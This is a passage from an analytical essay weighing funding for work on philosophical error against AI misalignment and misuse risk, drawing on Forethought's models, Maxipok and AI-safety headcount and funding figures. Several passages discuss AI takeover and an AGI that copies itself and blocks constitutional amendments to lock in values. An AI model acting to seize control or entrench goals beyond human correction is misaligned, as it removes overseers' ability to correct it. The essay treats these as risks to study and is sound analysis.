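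Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right moral views and act on them. People might ask AI advisers how to get more of what they already want, rather than what they ought to want, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same values, and even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

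"Convergence and Compromise" is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get almost everything they want. Trade works less well when several groups each want as many resources as they can get. Threats could also undo these gains. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good things, a civilization that spends 1% of its resources on carrying out the worst threats has a future worse than extinction.

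These considerations have led MacAskill to revise his estimate of F more than once. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. Some of the arguments in the essay raised it to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10%. With S at 80%, raising F from 1% to 10% reduces the ratio from 396 to 36. An estimate this unstable is a weak basis for setting precise budgets, although F would have to reach 80% for the two problems to be equal in scale.

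### How much of the shortfall is philosophical error

If F is 10%, philosophical error might account for only part of the missing 90%. People might keep exploiting digital workers for profit even though they know the workers suffer. A small group might seize power, making it less likely that anyone with good values has a say. Extortion might deprive groups with good values of much of what they want, or a majority might ban something that only a minority understands to be valuable. Competition could also produce a future that nobody chose. Correct philosophy wouldn't fix any of these failures on its own.

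Some of the failures that reduce F (flourishing) are misuse. A coup counts against S (survival) if the new regime makes the future nearly worthless, but against F if it leaves a modest share of the value. Some AI takeovers could also leave enough value to count against F. Forethought acknowledges that this division is unintuitive and keeps it for lack of a better one. MacAskill lists preventing human concentration of power among the promising ways to improve flourishing. Attributing the whole shortfall in F to philosophical error would therefore overstate the value of preventing such error, because part of the shortfall comes from the risk of coups.

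Moral disagreement doesn't always involve error either. If there are objective moral facts, at least one side in a fundamental moral disagreement is mistaken. But if there are none, two people who have reflected as carefully as they wish may still want different things, and one may see the other as wasting half the universe even though the other has made no mistake. Research can help someone who would change their mind on further reflection, but it can't remove a conflict between people who wouldn't.

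We can write F as P × Q to separate philosophical error from other causes of lost value. P is the share of value that a surviving civilization keeps despite philosophical error, and Q is the share it keeps despite the other causes. This split is not part of Forethought's model, and the values of P and Q below are invented for illustration.

The expected value of the future becomes S × P × Q. Eliminating philosophical error sets P to 1 and gains S × Q × (1 − P). Eliminating existential catastrophe sets S to 1 and gains (1 − S) × P × Q. Dividing the first gain by the second cancels Q:

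Ratio = S × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − S))

The ratio exceeds 1 only if P is below S. Here is how it changes when S is 80% and F stays at 10%:

| P | Q | Gain from eliminating philosophical error | Ratio to the 2 points from certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 72 points | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 32 points | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 points | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 2 points | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 points | 0.4 |

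The ratio of 36 applies to philosophical error only if nothing else lowers F. If P is 0.5, philosophical error alone halves the value of the future, and the ratio is 4. If P is 0.9, existential catastrophe is a larger problem than philosophical error, even though F is still 10%.

A low F is therefore not enough to show that philosophical error has the larger scale. We also need an estimate of P, and the forecasts of catastrophe suggest that it is fairly high. Given Christiano's and Alexander's guesses, a 1 to 15% chance of philosophical error is reasonable. Suppose the chance is 15% and each such error loses nearly all the value. The errors would take up 15 of the 80 percentage points in which humanity survives, so P would be about 0.81. That is just above S, so survival would still be the larger problem, though narrowly.

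But those guesses concern dramatic failures, while P also includes mistakes that nobody would report as a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten independent questions, and for each there is a 10% chance that society acts on a wrong answer that halves the value of the future. Each question reduces expected value by 5%, so P is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6, and the ratio is 2.7. Whether P is above or below S therefore depends largely on how many questions could each eliminate a large share of the value. "No Easy Eutopia" and its critics disagree about this too.

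P and Q can also interact. If slave owners convince themselves that slaves feel little pain, their selfishness has produced a philosophical error. The same could happen with owners of digital minds. Whether better philosophy helps depends on whether the owners would act differently once they learned the truth. If they wouldn't, the loss belongs to Q.

The value of philosophy also depends on how well the rest of society works. With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.2, eliminating philosophical error gains 8 points. If society had already solved every problem in Q, eliminating philosophical error would gain 40, because people would act on the right answers instead of ignoring them. Eliminating the problems in Q first would gain 32 points, four times as much as eliminating philosophical error first. Q therefore matters to a funder choosing between philosophy and preventing coups. It doesn't affect the comparison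 with survival, since a higher Q makes rescued futures more valuable too.

Misuse needs its own calculation because it lowers both S and Q. Suppose misalignment accounts for 14 of the 20 points of existential risk and misuse for the other 6. At an F of 10%, eliminating these risks would raise expected value by 1.4 and 0.6 points respectively. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a lasting dictatorship reduces the value of a surviving future by three quarters. Preventing that would raise F from 10% to about 11.8% and add another 1.4 points. Misuse would then reduce expected value by about 2 points, more than misalignment does, even though it causes less than half as much existential risk. AI takeovers that leave the future some value would need a similar adjustment.

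### When dangerous worlds are also badly run

The estimate so far treats S and F as independent, but the same weaknesses in a society may lower both. A society that nearly destroys itself is probably bad at other things too. If so, the futures a funder rescues from catastrophe are worse than average, and F overstates the value of saving them.

Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F averages 10% and the risk averages 20%, as before.

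Suppose we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe. The prior chance of being in the badly run world and preventing a catastrophe was 0.5 × 0.38 = 19%, and for the well-run world it was 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%. So the chance that we are in the badly run world is now 19 out of 20, or 95%. The saved future is worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average, instead of 10%, so preventing a catastrophe is about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

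Multiplying the two averages also gives the wrong expected value, 0.8 × 10% = 8%. The well-run world survives 98% of the time and contributes 0.5 × 0.98 × 19% = 9.31%, while the badly run one contributes 0.5 × 0.62 × 1% = 0.31%, so the expected value is about 9.6%. The formula S × F still holds if F is the value of the future given survival, as the formula defines it. F is then 9.6 / 80, or about 12%. This is higher than 10% because the well-run world is more likely to survive, whereas the 10% average weights both worlds equally.

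In this example, certain survival would raise the expected value from 9.6% to 10%, a gain of 0.4 points instead of 2. Perfect flourishing would still add about 70 points. If errors remove the same share of value in both worlds, eliminating them does more good than eliminating existential catastrophe whenever P is below about 0.96, a weaker condition than P below 0.8.

The correlation also affects work on flourishing, but much less. If philosophical research makes a difference only in the badly run world, each point it adds to F is worth 0.62 points, since that world survives 62% of the time. If the research were equally likely to help in both worlds, each point would be worth 0.8. The correlation therefore discounts work on flourishing by about a fifth, compared with four fifths for work on survival.

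The example assumes a nineteenfold difference in both risk and flourishing, which is extreme. Suppose instead that the risks are 15% and 25%, which keeps the average the same. If a rescue succeeds, there is then a 62.5% chance that we are in the badly run world, and F falls only to about 7.8%. Making survival certain gains 1.6 points, and philosophical error is the larger problem if P is below about 0.85.

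There are also reasons to expect a weaker correlation for misalignment. Its danger depends partly on how hard alignment is, which is a fact about the technology rather than how well society is run. Forethought also describes how the correlation could be reversed. If computers can in principle do far more with each calculation than they do now, AI may become dangerous more quickly, but a surviving civilization could also create more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save better-than-average futures. Forethought considers this argument the weaker of the two but calls the question debatable.

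## Testing the argument that survival comes first

A funder could accept that flourishing has greater scale than survival, even 36 times greater as in MacAskill's illustration, and still put survival first. Not every part of the case for doing so depends on how good the future would be.

### The case for survival

Unlike extinction, many mistakes can be reversed. A society that survives with a false theory of consciousness may discover the error and change course. If it can always do so, the only loss from philosophical error is the value missed before the correction, which is tiny compared with the value of the billions of years that could follow. Survival also preserves the chance to fix problems nobody has thought of yet.

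Toby Ord turns this idea into a plan in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the total risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The total matters because even a small risk that recurs every year makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually. Humanity would then hold a long reflection on what is worth doing, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. Most philosophy can wait for the long reflection, so work that gets people safely to existential security takes priority.

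Ord's plan requires more than survival for safety, since he also counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. The order of the phases is also hard to keep if reaching security takes a powerful world government or a very capable AI, since people would have to make some lasting decisions about values before reflecting on them.

People with very different moral views agree that extinction would be terrible, which is another reason to put survival first. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk, opens with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse. People can agree with him because future generations would never live, because our projects would never be finished, because every nation, culture and family would end, or because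 art and science would end. A donor can therefore oppose extinction without choosing among these views, and rival governments can cooperate to prevent it. Those governments would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future.

Someone who regrets humanity's unfinished projects and someone who regrets the trillions of lives that would never be lived both agree that extinction is very bad. But they may disagree completely about how it compares with a mediocre future, which is the comparison a funder has to make.

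Extinction would also kill everyone alive. With about eight billion people in the world, reducing the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation. A philosophical error need not kill anyone, so a funder who cares mainly about people alive today has a clear reason to prefer work on misalignment and on the deadlier kinds of misuse.

The best-known argument for those who care about the long run is in Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 people alive at once. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars means more than 10^13 fewer lives.

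Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor rushing. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might delay settling them by years or decades. If settled galaxies lasted only a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, as much as we would expect to lose from one extra percentage point of existential risk. He therefore told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later generalized this advice into Maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance that we avoid existential catastrophe.

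The value of preventing extinction depends on how long civilization would then last, as well as on how large the future could be. *High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth if r is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds only a tenth of a century's value, because later dangers would probably end civilization soon afterwards.

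The gain becomes enormous if risk is high now but later falls to a very low level. The paper calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis and describes it as poorly supported. For example, if the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.01% in every century after that, the future is worth about 6,400 centuries, and the same cut from 20% to 18% gains about 160 centuries.

Doubts that extinction risk will fall after the current "time of perils" weaken the long-run cases for flourishing and survival about equally, since good values do good only for as long as civilization lasts. But these doubts don't weaken the case for survival based on the interests of people alive today. A funder who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries anyway should therefore lean toward survival.

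### Why Maxipok needs Dichotomy

"Astronomical Waste" shows that safety matters more than speed, but it doesn't compare safety with making the future better. The philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out this gap in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He agreed that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future. But preventing a catastrophe is just one example of what he called a trajectory change, a lasting change in how the world develops. The US Constitution is a smaller example, because its drafters could easily have written something else and it is now hard to change. Beckstead saw no general argument that reducing existential risk does more good than other trajectory changes.

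Bostrom replied by email that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many likely futures lie in between, one would need "a more complicated calculation".

That condition is the target of Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They call it Dichotomy and define it as the claim that the difference life from Earth makes to the universe is almost certain to be either close to zero or very high, whatever we do. Their argument relies on splitting an action's effect on expected value into two parts:

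Change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x refers to the action, and b to a baseline in which the funder wastes the money. The action's existential impact, (Px − Pb) × Kb, is the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. Its trajectory impact, Px × (Kx − Kb), is the value it adds by making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

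MacAskill and Assadi illustrate how reducing extinction risk can conflict with making the future better. Suppose small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction from them this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero. But it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times.

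Suppose we ignore all other risks and set the value of the future without the government at 100. Forming the government raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1, so its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1. It also lowers the value of the future if we survive from 100 to 95, so its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the world is better off without the government, although Maxipok favors creating it.

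This result depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the government would raise the expected value from 90 to 95, and the two options have equal expected value at a risk of 5%. The result also depends on the government being permanent. If its powers lapsed after fifty years unless people renewed them, it might still prevent the attack with almost no loss to the long-term future. A funder who gives extra weight to people alive today would also count the 80 million expected deaths that the government prevents.

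If Dichotomy were true, authoritarian control would either ruin the future or make almost no difference to it, so the case of a permanent 5% loss could not arise. More generally, K could hardly change, every action would have a tiny trajectory impact, and the best actions would be those that reduce existential risk.

But even if Dichotomy is true, false theories could lead to the bad futures, as could engineered plagues. To conclude that misalignment and misuse deserve priority over philosophical error, we also have to believe that surviving societies rarely lose nearly everything through their own mistakes. The arguments for Dichotomy have very different implications for whether that is true.

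### Would a good enough society improve until it was near-best?

Bostrom suggested to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilizations would, over time, "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi interpret this as the claim that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve something like 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough, while others escape.

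This would be very good news, because all but the worst philosophical errors would correct themselves. But nothing seems to guarantee it. An immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care. Or, if learning it would change the dictator's goals, the dictator might avoid moral arguments to keep those goals. With no rivals, the dictator would also face no evolutionary pressure to change.

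A more interesting argument for convergence is that if future people are rich enough, even those with weak moral motives will spend nearly everything on doing good. People may get diminishing satisfaction from spending on themselves but not from spending on doing good. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on doing good, so someone with 2,000 units gives away half, and someone with a million gives away 99.9%.

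MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't level off like this. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. A person who wants to be the richest alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, they will compete for resources without limit.

Their other reply, which is more relevant to philosophical error, is that people who spend nearly everything on doing good may be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their favorite god. The person with a million units would then waste 99.9% of them. Greater wealth would make the mistake worse, since more of the world's resources would go to whatever people believed was right.

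People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might share their evidence and come to agree. But agreement would only make their societies similar. If the shared evidence is misleading, they will all make the same mistake.

A weaker version of Bostrom's suggestion is still plausible, since societies do sometimes correct their moral errors. Such corrections can greatly change the comparison with survival. If the chance of survival is 80% and errors would halve the future's value, eliminating those errors gains four times as much as eliminating existential catastrophe. If later generations would recover half of the lost value without our help, it gains only about 1.3 times as much.

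### Does value have an upper limit?

Dichotomy could also hold because near-best futures are easy to reach. On one possible view, for example, a future's value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a certain ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, most surviving societies will get close to it, and differences between them will hardly matter.

Many people find a ceiling on how good the future can be intuitive. Few would trade a guarantee of Forethought's "common-sense utopia" for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi share this intuition. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is worth any sacrifice.

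The intuition that we should refuse the gamble is weaker support than it seems, because refusing implies only that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the alternative's value. Refusing would still be right if the utopia had just 1% of that value.

The argument also works only if the ceiling is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, most futures will fall far short of it. If it is so low that the world has almost reached it already, a long future can add little value, and the longtermist case for preventing extinction disappears. And if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the best choice today can depend on the happiness of ancient societies or distant aliens, which MacAskill and Assadi consider absurd.

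They rely most on a case about suffering. Suppose the whole solar system will be filled with beings who live very long lives in agony. You can prevent this with a machine that will probably end civilization painlessly, but might instead create ten times as many suffering beings. If you would use the machine only when the chance of the larger hell was below about one in ten, you think ten times as much suffering is about ten times as bad. It also seems that you could always make a hell much worse by making it bigger, so that there is no limit to how bad things can get.

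If there is a low limit on how good a future can be and no limit on how bad, Dichotomy fails, because bad futures can range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad. Survival may then not be worth the risk. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If a good future in one of them is already close to the upper limit, using all of them to create suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10^22 chance of that outcome would then make the expected value of survival negative, which would be a reason to welcome extinction.

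The argument needs only a minuscule probability that vast numbers of beings will live such lives. They might not go on living if they could choose to die, but someone might create them as a threat and deny them that choice. The argument doesn't work against a view that limits badness as well as goodness, although MacAskill and Assadi find such a limit very implausible.

For a funder who believes there is a low limit on how good the future can be, many of the philosophical errors that worry Forethought matter little. Choosing happiness over friendship, or settling one galaxy instead of billions, would still leave the future close to the best possible. Errors that cause suffering would matter as much as ever, so research on whether digital minds can suffer would be much more valuable than research on which of two good futures is better.

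### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third possible support for Dichotomy is what MacAskill and Assadi call "extremity of the best". They use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. The claim is that valorium is more than a thousand times as valuable, per unit of resources, as the average of the other good things people are likely to produce. If so, a society that makes valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other society's future would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

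Some testimony supports this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said the seconds of bliss before his epileptic seizures seemed worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Psychophysics, which studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli, gives some evidence on the other side. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so a tenfold increase in the stimulus produces much less than a tenfold increase in the sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. But this pattern could hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are enormously better than others. Holding newborn twins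 may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, and both may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

Our preferences about gambles also count against the claim. Suppose you can choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble that gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neutral on average. Most people would probably take the guarantee. That suggests they don't consider the best possible experience a thousand times better than the best they have had, though they may be unable to imagine it.

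Human experience may be a poor guide here because we didn't evolve to be happy. An animal can be killed in minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain anything as important in the same time. This may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than great joy, and other kinds of minds might not have this limitation. The question is even harder if value also depends on things like beauty. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic.

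If the claim is true, it doesn't help the case for putting survival ahead of avoiding philosophical error. A free and prosperous society could last for billions of years and still be almost worthless because it never found out what valorium was. People would have to survive, identify the best use of resources and choose it. Maxipok would still be correct, but philosophical error would be one of the greatest existential risks, perhaps greater than misalignment.

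### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi also give two general arguments against Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of the resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best one. Raising their share to 31% would add about one percentage point without preventing any catastrophe. Individuals may also split their budgets between selfish and moral aims, which makes intermediate outcomes even more likely.

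This argument seems to work less well if there are many groups. Suppose each of 10,000 equally large groups has an independent 10% chance of producing valorium. The future is then almost certain to be worth between 9% and 11% of the best future. All surviving futures would have about the same value, so it might seem that we could influence only whether humanity survives until the division.

But we may still be able to change a predictable outcome. If better moral reasoning raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth. The groups also wouldn't be independent if they all relied on similar AI advisers or inherited the same false theory. Their mistakes would then add up instead of canceling out, and correcting the theory before the groups separated would help them all.

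The other argument is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best things are. If we mix a distribution that has two sharp peaks with one that is spread out, the result is not sharply divided.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this reasoning is too quick. Suppose we give equal credence to a view on which the future is worth either 0 or 1,000 units and a view on which it could be worth anything from 0 to 10. The first view then determines nearly all of the expected value, so we should act almost as if Dichotomy were true. This result depends on how we compare units of value between moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that and whether it is possible.

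On some methods of comparison, the "extremity of the best" view has this kind of influence. Forethought objects that these methods also let even more extreme views dominate. Suppose we give 10% credence to the view that the best uses are a thousand times better than others. It would be odd to give less than a hundredth of that credence, or 0.1%, to the view that they are 100,000 times better. Each view then contributes at least 100 units to the expected value of the best uses. If we give 0.001% credence to the view that they are ten billion times better, that view contributes 100,000 units. The expected value grows without limit as we consider more extreme ratios.

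That is a good reason to distrust the methods, but it doesn't show which method to use instead. It is also in some tension with "No Easy Eutopia", where MacAskill favors methods that give more influence to views on which value has no limit. Uncertainty makes it hard to be confident in Dichotomy or to say how far it is from the truth.

### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still believe that survival comes first if they think the effects of everything else eventually fade. Empires fall and ideologies lose their followers. Over millions of years, even a global dictatorship might make no difference to how the future turns out. If so, we can change the far future only by preventing extinction, and correcting a society's philosophical errors has only temporary benefits.

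This view, which Forethought calls persistence skepticism, would justify maximizing the chance that civilization survives in some form, rather than Maxipok. An AI that killed everyone could still carry on the civilization humans had started. If the difference between an AI civilization and a human one also fades eventually, preventing AI takeover has no special long-run value. A funder therefore can't use this view to favor work on misalignment over work on philosophical error, except by appealing to the interests of people alive today.

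MacAskill and Assadi's main reply is that lock-in may make the future unlike the past. Lock-in happens when civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen.

The first is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die and their successors think differently. An AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and check its current goals against the original version. It could also stop anyone from amending the constitution.

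The second is through the settlement of space. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, for instance by surrounding it with dust clouds or threatening to destroy its resources. The first groups to arrive could then keep their territory and their values indefinitely.

Earlier events can also have permanent effects by influencing who is in charge when lock-in becomes possible. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, a regime that would once have been brief could last forever.

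An AGI might not preserve values as well as this suggests. It would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it understands the concepts in its constitution. A rational agent may also sometimes act at random, which gives the system small chances to escape lock-in. Those chances add up over time, so a locked-in state with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each century will probably end within 70,000 years. For it to have a better than one-in-three chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of ending could be no more than about 1 in 10 million per century.

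That is an extraordinary degree of stability, but the long-run case for survival depends on something similar. Civilization can't last a billion years unless the risk of extinction also becomes extremely low. The technologies that would make this possible, such as backups and widely separated settlements, might also preserve institutions and values. So it is hard to be confident both that humanity will last a billion years and that nothing we do about its values will last.

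Lock-in also weakens the argument that survivors can fix their mistakes later. They can do that only if their institutions still allow it, and a society might use its first AGI to enforce a false theory before anyone finds the error. Whether better AI could do the necessary philosophy in time is a separate question.

### What the critics of *Beyond Existential Risk* dispute

Cotton-Barratt objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, on the EA Forum, that a rule of thumb can't be false, and Bostrom wrote that Maxipok is at best a rule of thumb. The right test is how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow, and one imaginary example of a world government can't settle that.

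MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter principle: whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They suggest 90% and 88% of the maximum as possible thresholds for the two. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure he would have accepted this principle even when he generally believed in Maxipok. He adds that it needs an equally strong form of Dichotomy. He finds that form implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom held it. His complaint applies more strongly to Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the short version of the paper, because the full paper explicitly replaces Bostrom's rule with its own.

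The objection is fair, and Bostrom's email to Beckstead supports it. He accepted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary with them. He also suggested that a promising goal would be a civilization we could trust to handle moral uncertainty well and to find compromises where it can't resolve that uncertainty. People who worry about philosophical error want something close to this. But many people have used Maxipok as a reason to work only on specific existential risks, and the paper's arguments do apply to those people.

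Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that most possible lock-ins that would predictably lead away from the best outcomes in the long term would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value. If so, they would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

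Part of this disagreement is only about definitions. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction, a 74% chance of a future worth 4% of the best feasible one, and a 6% chance of a future worth 84%. Under Forethought's definitions, the chance of survival is 80% and F, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10%. If we instead count every future worth less than 10% as an existential catastrophe, the existential risk is 94%. The overall expected value is 8% in both cases. Turning one percentage point of extinction into an average surviving future adds 0.1 percentage points of expected value, and turning one point of the poor future into the good one adds 0.8. These gains don't depend on the definition, so a funder should make the same choice under either.

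The substantive disagreement is about how much of the danger comes from moderate losses. For example, a 3% chance of an error that destroys all the value of the future and a 10% chance of one that destroys 30% of it both reduce expected value by 3%, but someone following Maxipok would work only on the first. This person misses little if Cotton-Barratt is right that most lock-ins with predictable effects are drastic, but may miss a great deal if moderate lock-ins are common, as MacAskill and Assadi believe. Neither side has measured how common moderate lock-ins are.

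Instead of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space. Cotton-Barratt objects that they don't show that pursuing these goals would do more good than following Maxipok. Beckstead recognized a version of this problem in 2013, writing that the effects of smaller trajectory changes are often impossible to predict. He took it as a reason to favor broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems, over plans that depend on one specific prediction.

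Work on survival faces similar uncertainty. A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that people don't know how to reduce existential risk from AI either, since they disagree about whether to slow development or press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous. Still, it is usually easier to tell whether a vaccine or a security measure works than whether a society has become wiser. So a funder who thinks moderate errors are common could still put survival first if the available work on those errors is too unlikely to change what gets locked in.

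## Counting who already works on each problem

One more person makes a bigger proportional difference to a problem that few people work on, so a funder needs to know roughly how many people and how much money each problem already has. The available counts for misalignment and misuse are rough but usable. The number of people working on philosophical error ranges from about one to thousands, depending on what we include.

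### People in AI safety

The best starting point is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total.

He looked for organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked at each one. For the non-technical organizations, he guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety.

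Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's list. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff rather than 10, and that the list lacked many Chinese groups and safety researchers at organizations that don't use that label. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought maybe a quarter of its work was relevant, though McAleese had counted it as 25 people. The first reader expected the undercounts to outweigh the overcounts, which seems likely, at least for AI companies.

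A later count of company staff is much higher. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* McAleese's tables list 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI. Replacing his 105 with the 373 would raise his total to about 1,370.

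Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to keep chatbots from driving users into psychosis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low but declined to provide their own.

None of these figures separates misalignment from misuse. When a reader asked about this, McAleese answered that the technical organizations cover both. Much of the work also applies to both. For example, someone who makes a model harder to trick into ignoring its safety training protects against misuse by terrorists, and may also learn something about controlling the model.

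The counts also omit most people who protect against misuse without specializing in AI. Cybersecurity, public health and policing each employ far more than 1,100 people, and all three fields would help against an AI-assisted attack. Misuse therefore probably has the most workers of the three problems, though few of them are preparing for much more capable AI.

### Money

Funding has recently grown much faster than McAleese's headcount, which rose by about 21% a year for technical staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

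| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on November 1, covers thirteen funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. Those with a figure for 2025 gave about $570 million that year. The true 2026 total is probably lower, since many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. The second-largest entry is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of its AI grants.

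Several of the largest grants are for alignment. Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Government-led programs can be much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies and foundations and has announced its first 60 grants.

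Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are the largest clear item of spending on misuse, although better defenses against pathogens also help against natural pandemics. In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million through 2031 for security in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. AI companies and philanthropists also set up the AI Safety Fund, with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

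These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If the 373 people in Glass.ai's count each cost $500,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, their employers would spend almost $190 million a year on them, excluding computing.

More money also doesn't mean proportionally more work. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and pay higher salaries, so tripling the budget may produce much less than triple the research. It says staff time is the main limit on its own growth. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. A new grantmaker on those teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

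Recruiters have an obvious reason to stress the need for new staff. But if the recruitment post is right, AI safety lacks skilled people more than money. A donor would then have more reason than a skilled job-seeker to consider philosophical error instead.

### Four ways to count work on philosophical error

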